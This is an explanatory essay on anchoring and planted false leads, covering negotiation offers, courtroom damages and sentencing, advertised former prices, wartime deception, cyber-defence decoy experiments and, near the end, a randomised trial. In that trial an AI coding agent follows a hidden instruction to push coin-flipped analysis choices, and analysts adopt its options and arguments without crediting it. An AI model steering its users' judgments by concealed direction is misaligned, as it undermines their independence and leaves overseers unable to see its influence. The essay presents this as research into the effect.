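The ranges come from the correction methods that produced a new estimate. Three of the four new estimates for going first were close to zero, so the familiar advice to make the first offer has weak support. The evidence for asking for more is stronger. Petrowsky and colleagues also found this effect in two preregistered experiments with more than 2,000 people, although the "seller" was a script that refused every offer below its opening price.

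Unlike the length of a river, a price in bargaining has no true value for the parties to find. A buyer who offers more after a high opening may have correctly inferred that the seller has other customers. In the experiments by Petrowsky and colleagues, buyers who received higher offers rated the seller as more powerful, and in the simpler of the two negotiations this rating was one of the better predictors of what they offered back. The experimenters assigned the offers at random, so the inference was wrong, but the buyers couldn't have known that. The figure of 1.14 therefore includes reasonable responses to what looked like information, and no study in the meta-analysis shows how large that share is. Petrowsky and colleagues left out experiments with openly random numbers, which would have helped to measure it.

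The same experiments offer little support for selective accessibility, although Petrowsky and colleagues use it in their abstract to explain the effect of high offers on counter-offers. Buyers who received higher offers reported thinking less about the good points of what they were buying, a pharmaceutical plant. Buyers who thought more about the good points did offer more, but the high first offer hadn't prompted those thoughts. Petrowsky and colleagues suggest that very high offers made buyers too angry to dwell on the plant's merits. They also asked about these thoughts only after the bargaining, so the answers may be a poor record of what buyers thought during it.

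### When a first offer backfires

Ambitious offers lead to more broken-off talks, and most studies leave those talks out when they average the final prices. This makes ambitious offers look better than they are. A demanding seller tends to lose the buyers who value the goods least, so her average price would rise even if her offer influenced nobody.

Whether an ambitious opening price leaves a seller better off depends on how much it raises the sale price and how often it ends the talks. In an invented example, a seller has a standing offer of $10,000 from a dealer. If she opens moderately, she sells to a private buyer for $12,000 in 95 talks out of 100 and to the dealer in the other five. Her average gain over the dealer's price is 0.95 × $2,000, or $1,900. If an ambitious opening raises the private sale price to $12,500, she needs to succeed in at least 76 talks out of 100 to do as well,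 because 0.76 × $2,500 is also $1,900. The meta-analysis doesn't show whether real sellers reach that break-even rate, because its estimate for broken-off talks comes from only seven studies, all of them about price alone.

Anger best explained why people who received high offers expected the talks to fail. An ambitious first offer can also hurt the seller later. *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014) reports that people who had faced one were less willing to negotiate with the same person again. Nearly all first-offer experiments involve a single meeting between strangers, so this effect doesn't show up in them.

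A first offer can also be too modest. A seller who opens at $12,000, not knowing that the buyer would pay $15,000, has anchored the talks against herself. An article from Columbia Business School on Galinsky's research therefore advises people to go first only if they know how the market, the other side and they themselves value the item. Someone facing a better-informed opponent is usually wiser to wait and learn from the opponent's number.

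In *The first-mover disadvantage* (2014), people lost the advantage of going first when their offer revealed that both sides wanted the same thing on some issue. For example, a job candidate might propose working in Chicago, where the recruiter also wants her. The recruiter can then pretend that Chicago is a concession and demand a lower salary in return. This is an exception, because across the studies in the meta-analysis that involved several issues or shared interests, ambitious first offers still helped the person who made them, though less than in other studies.

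A low opening offer can also make a later one look generous. Russell Korobkin and Guthrie asked students whether they would accept a final offer of $12,000 to settle a dispute over a defective car. Those whose opponent had opened at $2,000 were more likely to accept than those whose opponent had opened at $10,000, seemingly because the low opening had lowered what they expected to get. A defendant who opens with a fair offer and barely raises it may therefore do worse than one who opens with an insultingly low offer and makes the same final offer.

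### What a counter-offer does

The target of a first offer can set an anchor too, by making a counter-offer, but high first offers raised counter-offers in experiments by Petrowsky and colleagues. If the two sides tend to meet halfway, each extra dollar in the counter-offer adds fifty cents to the final price. Suppose a seller asks $20,000 for a car and the buyer had planned to offer $14,000. They would settle at $17,000. If the asking price leads the buyer to offer $16,000 instead, they settle at $18,000, and the anchor has cost the buyer $1,000.

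Orr and Guthrie report that, in a study of the sale of a water plant, the buyer's opening offer alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the final price. The two opening offers together accounted for 57.6 per cent, so the seller's reply added about 18 percentage points. That increase may not all reflect the influence of the reply, because a strong seller would make a higher counter-offer and also hold out for a higher price.

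### Precise offers

Some negotiators recommend asking for $5,015 instead of $5,000 because they think a precise figure makes the seller look well informed, so the other side moves less far from it. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that precision made little or no difference, but an experimenter supplied the numbers and nobody was bargaining, so participants had no reason to wonder how well informed the source was. In a negotiation, a precise offer could still change what people think of the person making it, even if precision has no effect by itself.

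That would also explain why precision sometimes does harm. In a preregistered experiment with 400 professional estate agents, a precise price helped the seller up to a point, but an excessively precise one backfired, for both a house and a motor yacht. In earlier work, experts took too much precision as a sign of incompetence. Other research, which included records from about 11,000 property sales, found that precise prices discouraged people from starting a negotiation because the seller seemed inflexible. An experiment that only measures counter-offers doesn't count those people. A seller who chooses $5,015 for effect risks losing buyers for a small gain from those who stay.

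### What a lawyer asks for

Juries have little to guide them when they decide how much money to award for pain. A lawyer who has tried many similar cases knows roughly what other juries have awarded, so the amount she requests is partly informative, even though she is paid to exaggerate. In 1996 Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein asked mock jurors to decide compensation for a woman who blamed her ovarian cancer on contraceptive pills. Each group read the same case with a different request. John Malouff and Nicola Schutte had run a similar experiment in 1989, about a serious leg injury for which the defendant had accepted blame.

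| Case | Amount requested | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | $100 | $990 |
| Cancer | $20,000 | $36,000 |
| Cancer | $5 million | $440,000 |
| Cancer | $1 billion | $490,000 |
| Leg injury | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Leg injury | $300,000 | $188,000 |
| Leg injury | $500,000 | $283,000 |
| Leg injury | $700,000 | $422,000 |

Between the lowest and highest requests in the leg-injury case, the award rose by 55 cents for each extra dollar requested. The effect was much weaker at the extreme requests in the cancer case, where raising the request 200-fold, from $5 million to $1 billion, raised the award by only about a tenth. Some researchers have reported a "boomerang" effect, in which an outrageous demand makes the plaintiff less credible and lowers the award, but others have looked for it and found none.

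*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) reports that larger requests in Chapman and Bornstein's study raised the awards without making the jurors think the woman had suffered more. So the jurors weren't treating the request as evidence of harm. They may still have treated it as evidence of what courts usually award for such harm. A lawyer can be a reasonable source for that, but not if she has picked the number to suit herself.

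Judges sometimes have a legal duty to ignore a number set by one side. Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave trial judges a description of a road accident. Some read that the plaintiff's lawyer had demanded $10 million at a failed settlement conference, a demand that is not admissible at trial. The others read only that the plaintiff wanted a lot of money. The average award was $2.21 million among judges who saw the figure and $808,000 among those who didn't. The medians were much closer, at $1 million and $700,000, so the figure must have raised the awards of a minority of judges far more than the typical judge's.

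When legislators limit damages, they can accidentally set an anchor that raises awards. In an experiment by Jennifer Robbennolt and Christina Studebaker, mock jurors considered punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation, for a patient who had caught HIV from a blood transfusion. With no legal limit, they awarded an average of about $5 million. A limit of $100,000 reduced this to $83,100, but a limit of $50 million raised it to $15 million. The limit also affected compensation, which it didn't cover. The average was $1.4 million under the lowest limit and $7.6 million under the highest.

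### Sentencing by dice

The prosecutor's demand has a similar effect in criminal cases. Birte Englich and Mussweiler gave German trial judges the file of a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 2 or 34 months. Judges who saw the lower demand gave an average sentence of just under 19 months, and those who saw the higher one gave nearly 30, an anchoring index of about a third. Judges have good reason to listen to a prosecutor, but Englich and Mussweiler found a similar effect when the suggestion came from a computer science student.

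In 2006 Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested a prosecutor's demand that carried no information. They gave 52 legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them roll a pair of dice to set the demand in months. The dice were loaded to total either 3 or 9. The participants said whether their sentence would be higher or lower than the total, then chose a sentence. Those who rolled 3 gave an average of 5.3 months, and those who rolled 9 gave 7.8, an anchoring index of 0.42.

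Dice carry no information about what sentence a shoplifter deserves, so this effect is an error. The experiment was small, and its effect size of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.2 to 1.4. It also used a written case with no consequences for anyone. Its index is slightly higher than the one for a realistic prosecutor's demand, which suggests that judges who follow a prosecutor aren't just deferring to her knowledge. However, the cases and participants differed, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

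### All the legal experiments together

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 93 effects from 29 experiments with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them lawyers, judges or law students. People who saw an anchor differed from those who saw none by an average d of 0.58. People with a high anchor differed from those with a low one by 0.91, a larger gap because the anchors moved the two groups in opposite directions. A standard correction for publication bias lowered these estimates to 0.40 and 0.62.

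Anchors affected legal professionals slightly less than lay people in both kinds of comparison (0.49 against 0.64, and 0.84 against 0.94), but neither difference was significant. Plaintiffs' requests had a larger effect than other anchors. When a second number countered the main anchor, such as a figure proposed by the defence, the main anchor's effect was smaller in experiments with an unanchored group (0.40 against 0.63) but larger in experiments that compared high and low anchors. Few studies tested a second number, so a defence lawyer can't count on a counter-offer to cancel the effect of the plaintiff's request.

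Medium anchors had larger effects than very high ones, though the difference was again not significant. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that a plaintiff should ask for a high sum but not an absurd one. Chapman and Bornstein's results fit this advice, since a request for $1 billion gained almost nothing over a request for $5 million.

The meta-analysis also compared anchors by their legal relevance. Against a group with no anchor, irrelevant numbers had an effect of 0.52 and relevant ones 0.59. Bystranowski and colleagues counted a number as irrelevant if the law told judges to ignore it, as with the $10 million demand, or if it came from an unrelated case. Judges can learn something from both kinds of number, so the similar effects don't show that nearly all of the effect is error. The loaded dice come much closer to testing a number with no information, but there are too few experiments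 like that one to give a reliable average for the courtroom.

### "Was $100, now $75"

A shop that advertises a reduction shows customers a former price alongside the one they will pay. A genuine former price helps customers who can't judge a coat's quality, because it shows what the shop thought other people would pay. But a false one looks the same on the label, and customers can rarely check it.

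In a simulated shopping task in 1988, Joel Urbany, William Bearden and Dan Weilbaker found that exaggerated former prices made people think that the shop normally charged more and that the offer was better value, even though people were sceptical of them. Donald Ngwe later studied sales at a fashion company's outlet shops, where many of the "original" prices were fictitious. At the same selling price, shoppers were more likely to buy when the fictitious price was higher. In research on prices more generally, Li and colleagues found that numbers related to a product had about twice the effect of openly random ones. This is roughly what we would expect if half of a related number's effect came from people treating it as information. A false "was" price exploits both this and the effect that even a random number has.

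American and European regulators both try to ensure that the higher former price in an advertised discount is true. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing*, a former price is legitimate if the seller openly offered the product at that price, in good faith and on a regular basis, for a reasonably substantial time, even if none sold. In the guides' example of a false former price, a retailer who normally sells a pen for $7.50 raises the price to $10 for a few days, then advertises a cut from $10 to $7.50. The guides aren't binding law, but the Commission can act against deceptive advertising under its general powers. Some states go further, including California, which bars sellers from advertising a former price unless it was the prevailing market price within the previous three months.

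The European Union has had a more mechanical rule since May 2022. A trader who announces a price reduction must state the lowest price they charged in at least the 30 days before it. Member states can make exceptions for perishable goods, products that have been on sale for less than 30 days and reductions that deepen in stages. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the supermarket chain Aldi Süd, that traders must also calculate any advertised percentage from that lowest price, rather than just print it in small type next to a higher one.

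The two approaches can give different answers. Suppose a shop sells a coat for $100 for two months, drops it to $70 for a week, returns to $100 for two weeks and then advertises "was $100, now $75". The American guides would probably allow this, because $100 was the regular price for a long time. Under the European rule the prior price is $70, so the shop can't call $75 a reduction.

Neither rule covers everything. A European trader can keep a price high for 31 days in a quiet season and then cut it. The 30-day rule also doesn't cover comparisons with a manufacturer's recommended price, as long as the trader makes clear that this is not the shop's own earlier price. General rules against misleading customers still apply. Both rules only concern whether the number is true. A shopper who gives too much weight to a genuine former price will still pay too much, just as an estate agent can rely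 too heavily on a genuine list price.

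## False leads in military deception and network defence

A false lead is a planted anchor that consists of an explanation or a piece of evidence instead of a number, such as a shop's false former price. An army hiding an invasion plan, or a company hiding its servers from hackers, usually wants an opponent to believe a wrong explanation. Researchers judge a false lead by what the target does next, such as where he keeps his troops or which machine he attacks.

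### Reinforcing what the target believes

Richards Heuer's *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), written at the US Naval Postgraduate School, applies research on judgment, including Tversky and Kahneman's, to deception between states. It focuses mainly on the intelligence analysts whom deceivers try to fool. Analysts work with vague and incomplete reports, and the vaguer the evidence, the more people rely on what they expect to see. Heuer concludes that it is much easier to reinforce a target's existing beliefs than to change them.

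A general who expects an attack in the north will read ambiguous reports as signs of one and find reasons to dismiss the rest. An enemy who plans to attack in the south therefore needs to do little to maintain the deception, which may even survive a leak of the real plan. Heuer's most extreme example comes from the Second World War, when British intelligence secretly controlled several German agents. The British tried to discredit one of them so that the Germans would trust the others more, but the Germans kept believing he was loyal, however blatantly he behaved like a controlled agent.

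First judgments last partly because of how evidence arrives. Analysts usually start on a problem early, when little is clear. Experiments have found that people who first see a blurred picture have trouble recognising it even after it sharpens. A minister who comes to the problem later, with better information, may see it more accurately than the analyst does. Later reports also arrive one at a time. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, a US review found that analysts had hastily compared each day's report with the previous day's and had not examined the evidence as a whole.

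Suppose an analyst puts the odds against an attack at 20 to 1. He then receives ten independent reports, each one and a half times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. Together they multiply the odds of an attack by 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58, which makes an attack nearly three times as likely as not. If he dismisses each report as too weak to matter, he will still put the odds at 20 to 1 against.

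Heuer lists anchoring among the causes, by which he means insufficient adjustment, as when an analyst raises his estimate of the chance of war from 10 per cent to 15 when he should raise it to 40. This doesn't cover an analyst who never thinks of what the enemy is actually planning. To explain that failure, Heuer cites research on hypothesis generation, which had found that people are poor at producing a full set of hypotheses.

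The fault-tree experiments showed that people also tend to overlook missing evidence. Heuer infers that deceivers need to worry less about what they leave out than about what they say. An analyst should ask what the enemy's preparations would look like if the suspected plan were real, whether anyone could have observed them, and what it means if nobody has.

People also tend to treat a fairly reliable report as a certain one. If a conclusion depends on three independent reports, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about half. Impressions can also outlast the discrediting of their source, as they did for the people who learned that their scores on the suicide-note task were false. Heuer thinks a double agent's reports could go on influencing a service that has discovered his betrayal. An officer can tell himself that those particular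 reports were true anyway, or doubt the accusation because it conflicts with the picture the agent's reports created.

### The order of the evidence

When a deceiver has to change the target's mind, Heuer advises starting with strong, obvious evidence that forces the target to take the false idea seriously, then quickly adding supporting evidence. He argues that if small hints come first, the target will have forgotten them, misread them or never noticed them by the time the dramatic evidence arrives, because they didn't fit anything he believed when he received them. Planners may still prefer to start with hints, expecting the dramatic evidence to make sense of them. But they are poor judges of how the target will see the hints, because they have spent months discussing the false story and the hints look clear to them.

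The advice is plausible and fits the finding that a first idea directs attention, as it did for the chess players. But Heuer infers the advice from general research on perception and memory and cites no experiment that compares the two orders.

### When the target suspects a trick

Being on guard doesn't necessarily help, because an analyst who becomes more suspicious will distrust the reports that fit badly with what he already believes. If the deceiver has built the deception on those beliefs, the reports the analyst distrusts will be the true ones.

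An analyst's own suspicion of deception can also be a false lead. Heuer describes the idea that an enemy is practising deception as "almost immune to disconfirmation", because a suspicious analyst can explain any contrary evidence as part of the plot. If a deceiver would produce the same reports as an honest opponent, no report can change the odds, and the analyst keeps his initial view. Heuer believes that this problem plagued the CIA's attempt to decide whether Yuri Nosenko, an apparent Soviet defector, was genuine. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely cover for an Egyptian attack.

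The historian Barton Whaley found ten cases in which one side obtained the other's detailed military plans before an attack. Five sets of plans were fabricated, and the targets believed all of them. The other five were genuine, and the targets rejected four as fabrications. The targets were therefore right in one case out of ten, while tossing a coin would have made them right in about five. A coin would do this badly only about once in a hundred sets of ten tosses. On Heuer's account, this may be because deceivers write false plans to match what the target expects, while real plans often aim at surprise, so a target who judges by his expectations will be wrong about both. But ten cases that a historian happened to find are weak evidence for a general rule.

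### Calais, 1944

Before the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, they tried to convince the Germans that any landing there would be the prelude to a much larger invasion at the Pas de Calais. This operation, called Fortitude South, simulated troop concentrations in south-east England and coordinated them with agents' reports, rumours and bombing (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, 1980). For six weeks after the landings, powerful German forces stayed near Calais to repel an invasion that the Allies never intended to launch.

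Much of this fits Heuer's account. The Channel is narrowest near Calais, and the Germans already thought an invasion there likely, so the Allies were reinforcing a belief. The Normandy landings should have counted heavily against that belief, but the false story presented them as a smaller first attack, so the Germans could accept that the landings were real and still expect the main invasion near Calais. The weeks that passed without a second landing were also evidence against the belief, and the Germans were slow to act on it.

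Other details of Fortitude South fit anchoring less well. Hitler and most of his generals kept considering a range of landing sites besides Calais and spread their troops from Belgium to Cherbourg. Daniel and colleagues distinguish deceptions that mislead, by making one wrong possibility more attractive, from deceptions that increase ambiguity, by making several possibilities plausible. On a scale from utter confusion to complete misdirection, they put Fortitude South about three quarters of the way to misdirection just before the landings. Their example of nearly pure misdirection is the German deception before the 1941 attack on the Soviet Union, which built on Stalin's expectation that Germany would issue an ultimatum first.

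Fortitude South was part of a wider plan, Bodyguard, which also threatened Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. These threats made Hitler consider more possibilities, and he kept forces in Norway and the Balkans that he needed in France. A false lead can therefore succeed by adding hypotheses rather than crowding out the right one.

Historians disagree about how much of the six-week delay the deception caused. Some credit it with keeping divisions out of the battle when they could have done the most damage. Others point out that German commanders had expected a landing near Calais well before the deception began, that Allied bombing of bridges and railways slowed every move towards Normandy, and that many of the divisions near Calais had little transport. Some writers suspect that Alexis von Roenne, who ran German army intelligence on the western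 Allies, knowingly overstated the number of divisions in Britain. If he did, part of the German error came from his false figures, which would have misled even a perfectly rational reader.

Keeping the troops at Calais doesn't show that the Germans thought a second landing likely. Suppose an unopposed landing there would have harmed them four times as much as moving the troops to Normandy would have helped. Holding the troops back was then the better choice as long as the chance of a second landing was above one in four. Daniel and colleagues separate three aims of a deception: to shape the target's beliefs, to influence his actions and to benefit from them. They would measure success by the benefit. By that standard, Fortitude South could have succeeded even if no German commander made a psychological error.

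Nobody can rerun June 1944 without the deception, so that case alone can't show which of these causes mattered. Heuer says he uses few historical examples partly because it is hard to show that a particular misjudgment came mainly from the mental tendency in question. He also repeated several laboratory experiments with intelligence analysts and got the usual results, but he calls these small, informal classroom demonstrations.

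Heuer cites Whaley's study of 68 strategic surprises and deceptions between 1914 and 1968, in which 91 per cent of the attempted deceptions succeeded and 79 per cent of cases exploited the target's preconceptions. These figures don't show whether exploiting preconceptions helps, because that would take separate success rates for deceptions that did and didn't do so. Suppose both percentages describe the same cases. If all the failures were among deceptions that didn't exploit preconceptions, the success rates were 100 per cent with and 57 per cent without, but if all the failures were among those that did, the rates were 89 per cent with and 100 per cent without. Historians probably also study successful deceptions more than failed ones, which would inflate the overall success rate.

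### Attackers as the target

Computer networks allow the missing experiment, since a researcher can plant a false lead in one copy of a network and leave it out of another. The first large attempt was the Tularosa study, which tested decoys, meaning fake machines that waste an attacker's time. According to *The Tularosa Study*, a paper on its design, more than 130 professional red teamers took part. (Red teamers are security specialists whom organisations hire to attack their own systems as a test.) Over two days, they attacked identical copies of a simulated network. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) sets out the four conditions:

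| | Told that there might be deception | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys in the network | Both | Decoys only |
| No decoys | Warning only | Control |

The warning-only group received a false lead in the form of a suspicion. According to the summary in *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021), participants who knew about the deception took much longer to act. Those who believed they were facing deception also expressed more confusion, self-doubt and frustration. This second result is weaker because the researchers assigned the warning but not the belief, and an attacker who is getting nowhere may become frustrated first and then suspect a trick. *Honeyquest* (2024) reports from the same line of research that decoys work even when attackers know about them or merely suspect them, so a defender may lose little by announcing them.

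Robert Gutzwiller and colleagues reanalysed the Tularosa data in 2018 and 2019 and reported signs of anchoring, confirmation bias and framing effects (different responses to the same facts worded as gains or as losses). These reanalyses suggest what to test next but don't establish much, because nobody had given one group an anchor and withheld it from another. An attacker who keeps returning to the first machine he found may be anchored to it, or may have a good reason to think it matters. *Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Capture-the-Flag Cybersecurity Competitions* (2025) makes similar complaints about the whole field, citing small samples, analysis after the fact and artificial settings.

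Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, who led the Tularosa research, went on to manage a US government programme that tests such biases directly. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, launched the programme, ReSCIND (Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defenses), in February 2024. Ferguson-Walter told CyberScoop that attackers routinely exploit human error and that defences should exploit attackers' errors too. IARPA paid several teams to find cues, called triggers, that bring out an attacker's biases, and ways to detect those biases from the attacker's behaviour.

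### A number in a password and half a scan

One of the teams, at the research institute SRI, ran its experiments as capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. Denker, Tinnel and colleagues (2025) report four such contests, held online between March and May 2025, in *SaikoCTF*. The team recruited a total of 187 players from 32 countries through hacker groups, university clubs and social media, according to SRI's project page, *Adaptive Security Through Cognitive Exploitation for Defense (ASCEND)*.

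Each player first took a skills test, then faced ten challenges over about 11 hours. Every bias had two similar challenges, so a player could do one with the trigger and one without. Two groups did them in opposite orders. Comparing players with themselves removes the effect of differences in skill, which are large among hackers. Using two challenges also prevented players from reusing a solution they remembered from the first.

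The anchoring challenge asked players to find a target server and port (a numbered entry point on a machine). In one version, they logged in to an administrator's computer with a password ending in "44", and only one of the ports they could choose contained a 4. In the other, the password contained a 9, and only one of the network addresses did too. Denker and colleagues expected susceptible players to unconsciously favour the option that shared the digit.

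None of the comparisons between challenges with and without the planted number was significant, and the number didn't predict a player's first, second or third choice of target. Denker and colleagues suggest that players were responding to the order in which the ports and addresses appeared, and that this position bias was stronger than any effect of the planted number. In another challenge, 72 per cent of players similarly worked through a row of folders from left to right.

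Position bias may be part of the explanation, but it was present with and without the number, so it could hide an effect only by leaving few players undecided. A simpler explanation is that a digit in a password is an incidental anchor, and such anchors had almost no effect in large replications. Choosing a port also isn't an estimate, since a port containing a 4 isn't meaningfully closer to 44. If all 187 players did both versions, the study had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. A large effect of this kind is therefore unlikely, but the study is weak evidence about ordinary anchoring experiments, in which people first answer a comparative question.

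The second pair of challenges planted an explanation, although Denker and colleagues classify it as a test of confirmation bias. In one version, players could log in to a machine as ordinary users and had to gain full control of it. The password for full control was in a hidden location. With the trigger, players received output from a common scanning program that pointed to a well-known flaw called Dirty COW, but the scan had stopped halfway. A player who ran it again would have found the password. In the other version, the planted file was a scan that listed two open services and marked one, a web server, as vulnerable to known attacks. The easier way in was through the other service, which let anyone log in anonymously.

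The odds that a player showed the bias by sticking to the planted weakness were about 13 times higher with the planted scan than without it. The change in percentage depends on how many players would have taken that path anyway. If 10 per cent would have, the planted scan raises the share to 59 per cent, and if half would have, it raises the share to 93 per cent. Denker and colleagues give only the odds ratio, but the effect is large in either case.

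With the planted scan, players also typed commands that differed more from the correct form in the instructions (effect size about 0.72). Denker and colleagues think players were so caught up in the planted information that they stopped caring how they ran the command. Some players may instead have typed different commands because they were pursuing a different attack.

Part of the odds ratio must reflect good sense, because a scan that reports a known flaw is a reason to try that flaw first, and players without the scan had less reason to think of it. The mistake is to keep trying after the attack has failed, or never to ask what the second half of the scan would have shown. A single odds ratio doesn't separate the sensible first attempt from the persistence. A better comparison would give the other players a complete scan that lists both the same flaw and the easier route. Both groups would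 then know about the flaw, and any remaining difference would come from what the half-finished scan left out, much as the shortened fault trees left out causes of a breakdown.

Players also know that someone designed the contest, so a file from the organisers is usually a clue. An intruder who finds half a scan on a real company's server can't assume the file is a clue, so the same trick might work less well on him.

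SRI also gave both kinds of challenge to 53 people at a security conference in Buenos Aires, but IARPA's data sheet for the event, *SaikoCTF* (2025), lists the analysis as unfinished. Until those results appear, SRI's only evidence on either trigger comes from the online contests.

### Decoy files and disguised servers

Charles River Analytics, another ReSCIND contractor, studied false leads in *CIRCE Study 3* (Guarino, Bhat and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-four experienced red teamers had to steal financial or personnel files, each in one session with a trigger and one without. The researchers planted decoys with names people would expect and gave the real files unexpected names and extensions. The attackers concentrated on the decoys and tended to steal fewer of the real files. But renaming a file makes it harder for anybody to find, so the drop doesn't all come from the attackers' expectations.

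*CIRCE Study 4*, the team's anchoring experiment, led attackers to expect honeypots, which are decoy machines that record what intruders do, and then made the most valuable servers look like honeypots. Attackers spent more time on the low-priority machines than on the disguised ones. Commanders in Whaley's cases made the same mistake when they rejected genuine plans as fabrications. The attackers' behaviour is less clearly anchoring, because an attacker who avoids a machine that looks like a trap is using the evidence in front of him. The study summaries give the direction of the results but not their size.

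Gonzalez, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Situated Cyber CogVuln Study (PsyCCDef)*, come closer to testing the effect of a planted number. They asked 111 people with a security background to play an attacker in an online survey illustrated with screenshots from a real test network. Anchor values in a file of scheduled tasks influenced their choices more than anchors in the names of machines found in a scan. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how familiar people are with the task, though the two situations also differed in other ways. The team's next experiment used a working network, with only 11 to 16 people in each condition, and its summary reports no effects.

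IARPA's summary of another project, *CASPAR Stage 2*, covers 13 biases, including anchoring, and describes the project's triggers as generally successful but gives no figures. The rule for the anchoring trigger records only whether a participant saw the extra anchoring information, so it can't show whether that information had any effect.

Triggers for other biases have had mixed results. In SRI's first published experiment, *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (2025), players spent 31 seconds on average on sites with no weakness when the trigger was present and 9.5 seconds when it wasn't. In the online contests, a trigger for the same bias had an effect of only about 0.19 standard deviations across 170 players, and the result just missed statistical significance. In *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025), participants who tended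 to stop searching after finding one weakness found 25 per cent fewer flags than the others. They resemble the chess players who stopped at the familiar checkmate, but lower skill might explain both why they stopped early and why they found fewer flags.

In the most realistic of the ReSCIND experiments, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiment 3*, Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025) gave 22 red teamers two eight-hour days in a simulated company network with about 40 devices and 25 triggers meant to set off cognitive biases. The triggers targeted five biases, but not anchoring. Three of the five produced at least marginally significant differences, and the effects tended to be smaller for experts than for novices. If false leads also work less well on experts, they would protect defenders least against the attackers they most need to stop. The comparison group seems to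 have come from a separate round of the experiment, which *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes as a control without triggers. The rounds may have differed in other ways, such as who took part, so the triggers may not explain all the differences.

Beltz and colleagues also noticed that a trigger helped one attacker. It seems to have kept the participant working on one machine instead of moving on, and the participant achieved more of the objectives as a result. A defender who plants a false lead has to be sure it points away from anything valuable.

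## Advice from AI systems, and AI systems that are themselves anchored

The defenders in the previous section planted false leads to make attackers fail. An AI assistant can have a similar effect on the people it is meant to help, because its suggestion often arrives before they have formed their own view. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, tested this in a randomised trial, summarised in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

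### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 professional analysts data about a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory service raised the farms' productivity, then recommend expanding the service or ending it. The board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent. Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code on request. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the decisions they faced, each with two defensible answers:

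| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Adjust for differences in level between farms | Compare how much farms changed over time |
| Farms to cover | All members | Only those in the service |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By how much each farm produces |
| Recommendation | Expand | End |

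A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. A hidden instruction told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to give way if the data clearly pointed the other way.

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. They were so 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the other option.

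The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and could be chance (p = 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05). But the coin flips for the first four decisions predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. This is probably because the earlier choices determine the estimate, which then falls above or below the board's threshold. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 50 people, so its result is less certain than the 86 per cent. If it holds, an analyst who leaves the details to the agent and keeps only the final decision is keeping the step with the least left to decide.

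KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with about 7 per cent when it agreed. In 77 per cent of decisions, however, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a side.

Afterwards, 52 per cent of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but when they had to justify them, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. The others could have left it out without deceiving themselves, because "the agent recommended it" is a poor justification and an argument is no worse for having come from software. Still, a manager who read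 these explanations could not have told how much the agent had influenced the work.

The trial has several limits. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They told the agent to push one side, whereas ordinary assistants don't take sides so deliberately. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data.

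### Was it a mistake to follow the agent?

The analysts had good reason to trust the agent in general. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, serious flaws in method or code affected 55 per cent of analyses done without AI and 6 per cent of those done with the agent, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. But being good at code isn't evidence of being right about a choice between two defensible options, and the coin flip guaranteed that the agent's preference contained no information about which was better. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip, and they heard real arguments, so they may simply have been persuaded.

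Following the agent didn't make any single choice wrong, either, but it makes people's choices less independent. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If a board asks three analysts for separate opinions and all three use that agent, the board may get the same opinion three times and take the agreement as confirmation.

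The trial comes closer than most anchoring research to testing whether a first idea keeps people from considering others. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and in 39 per cent of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. This resembles the fault trees with missing branches. However, analysts who did neither may still have considered the other option and rejected it. To find out, the researchers would have to ask analysts to list the options they had considered.

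### Twenty images of tumour tissue

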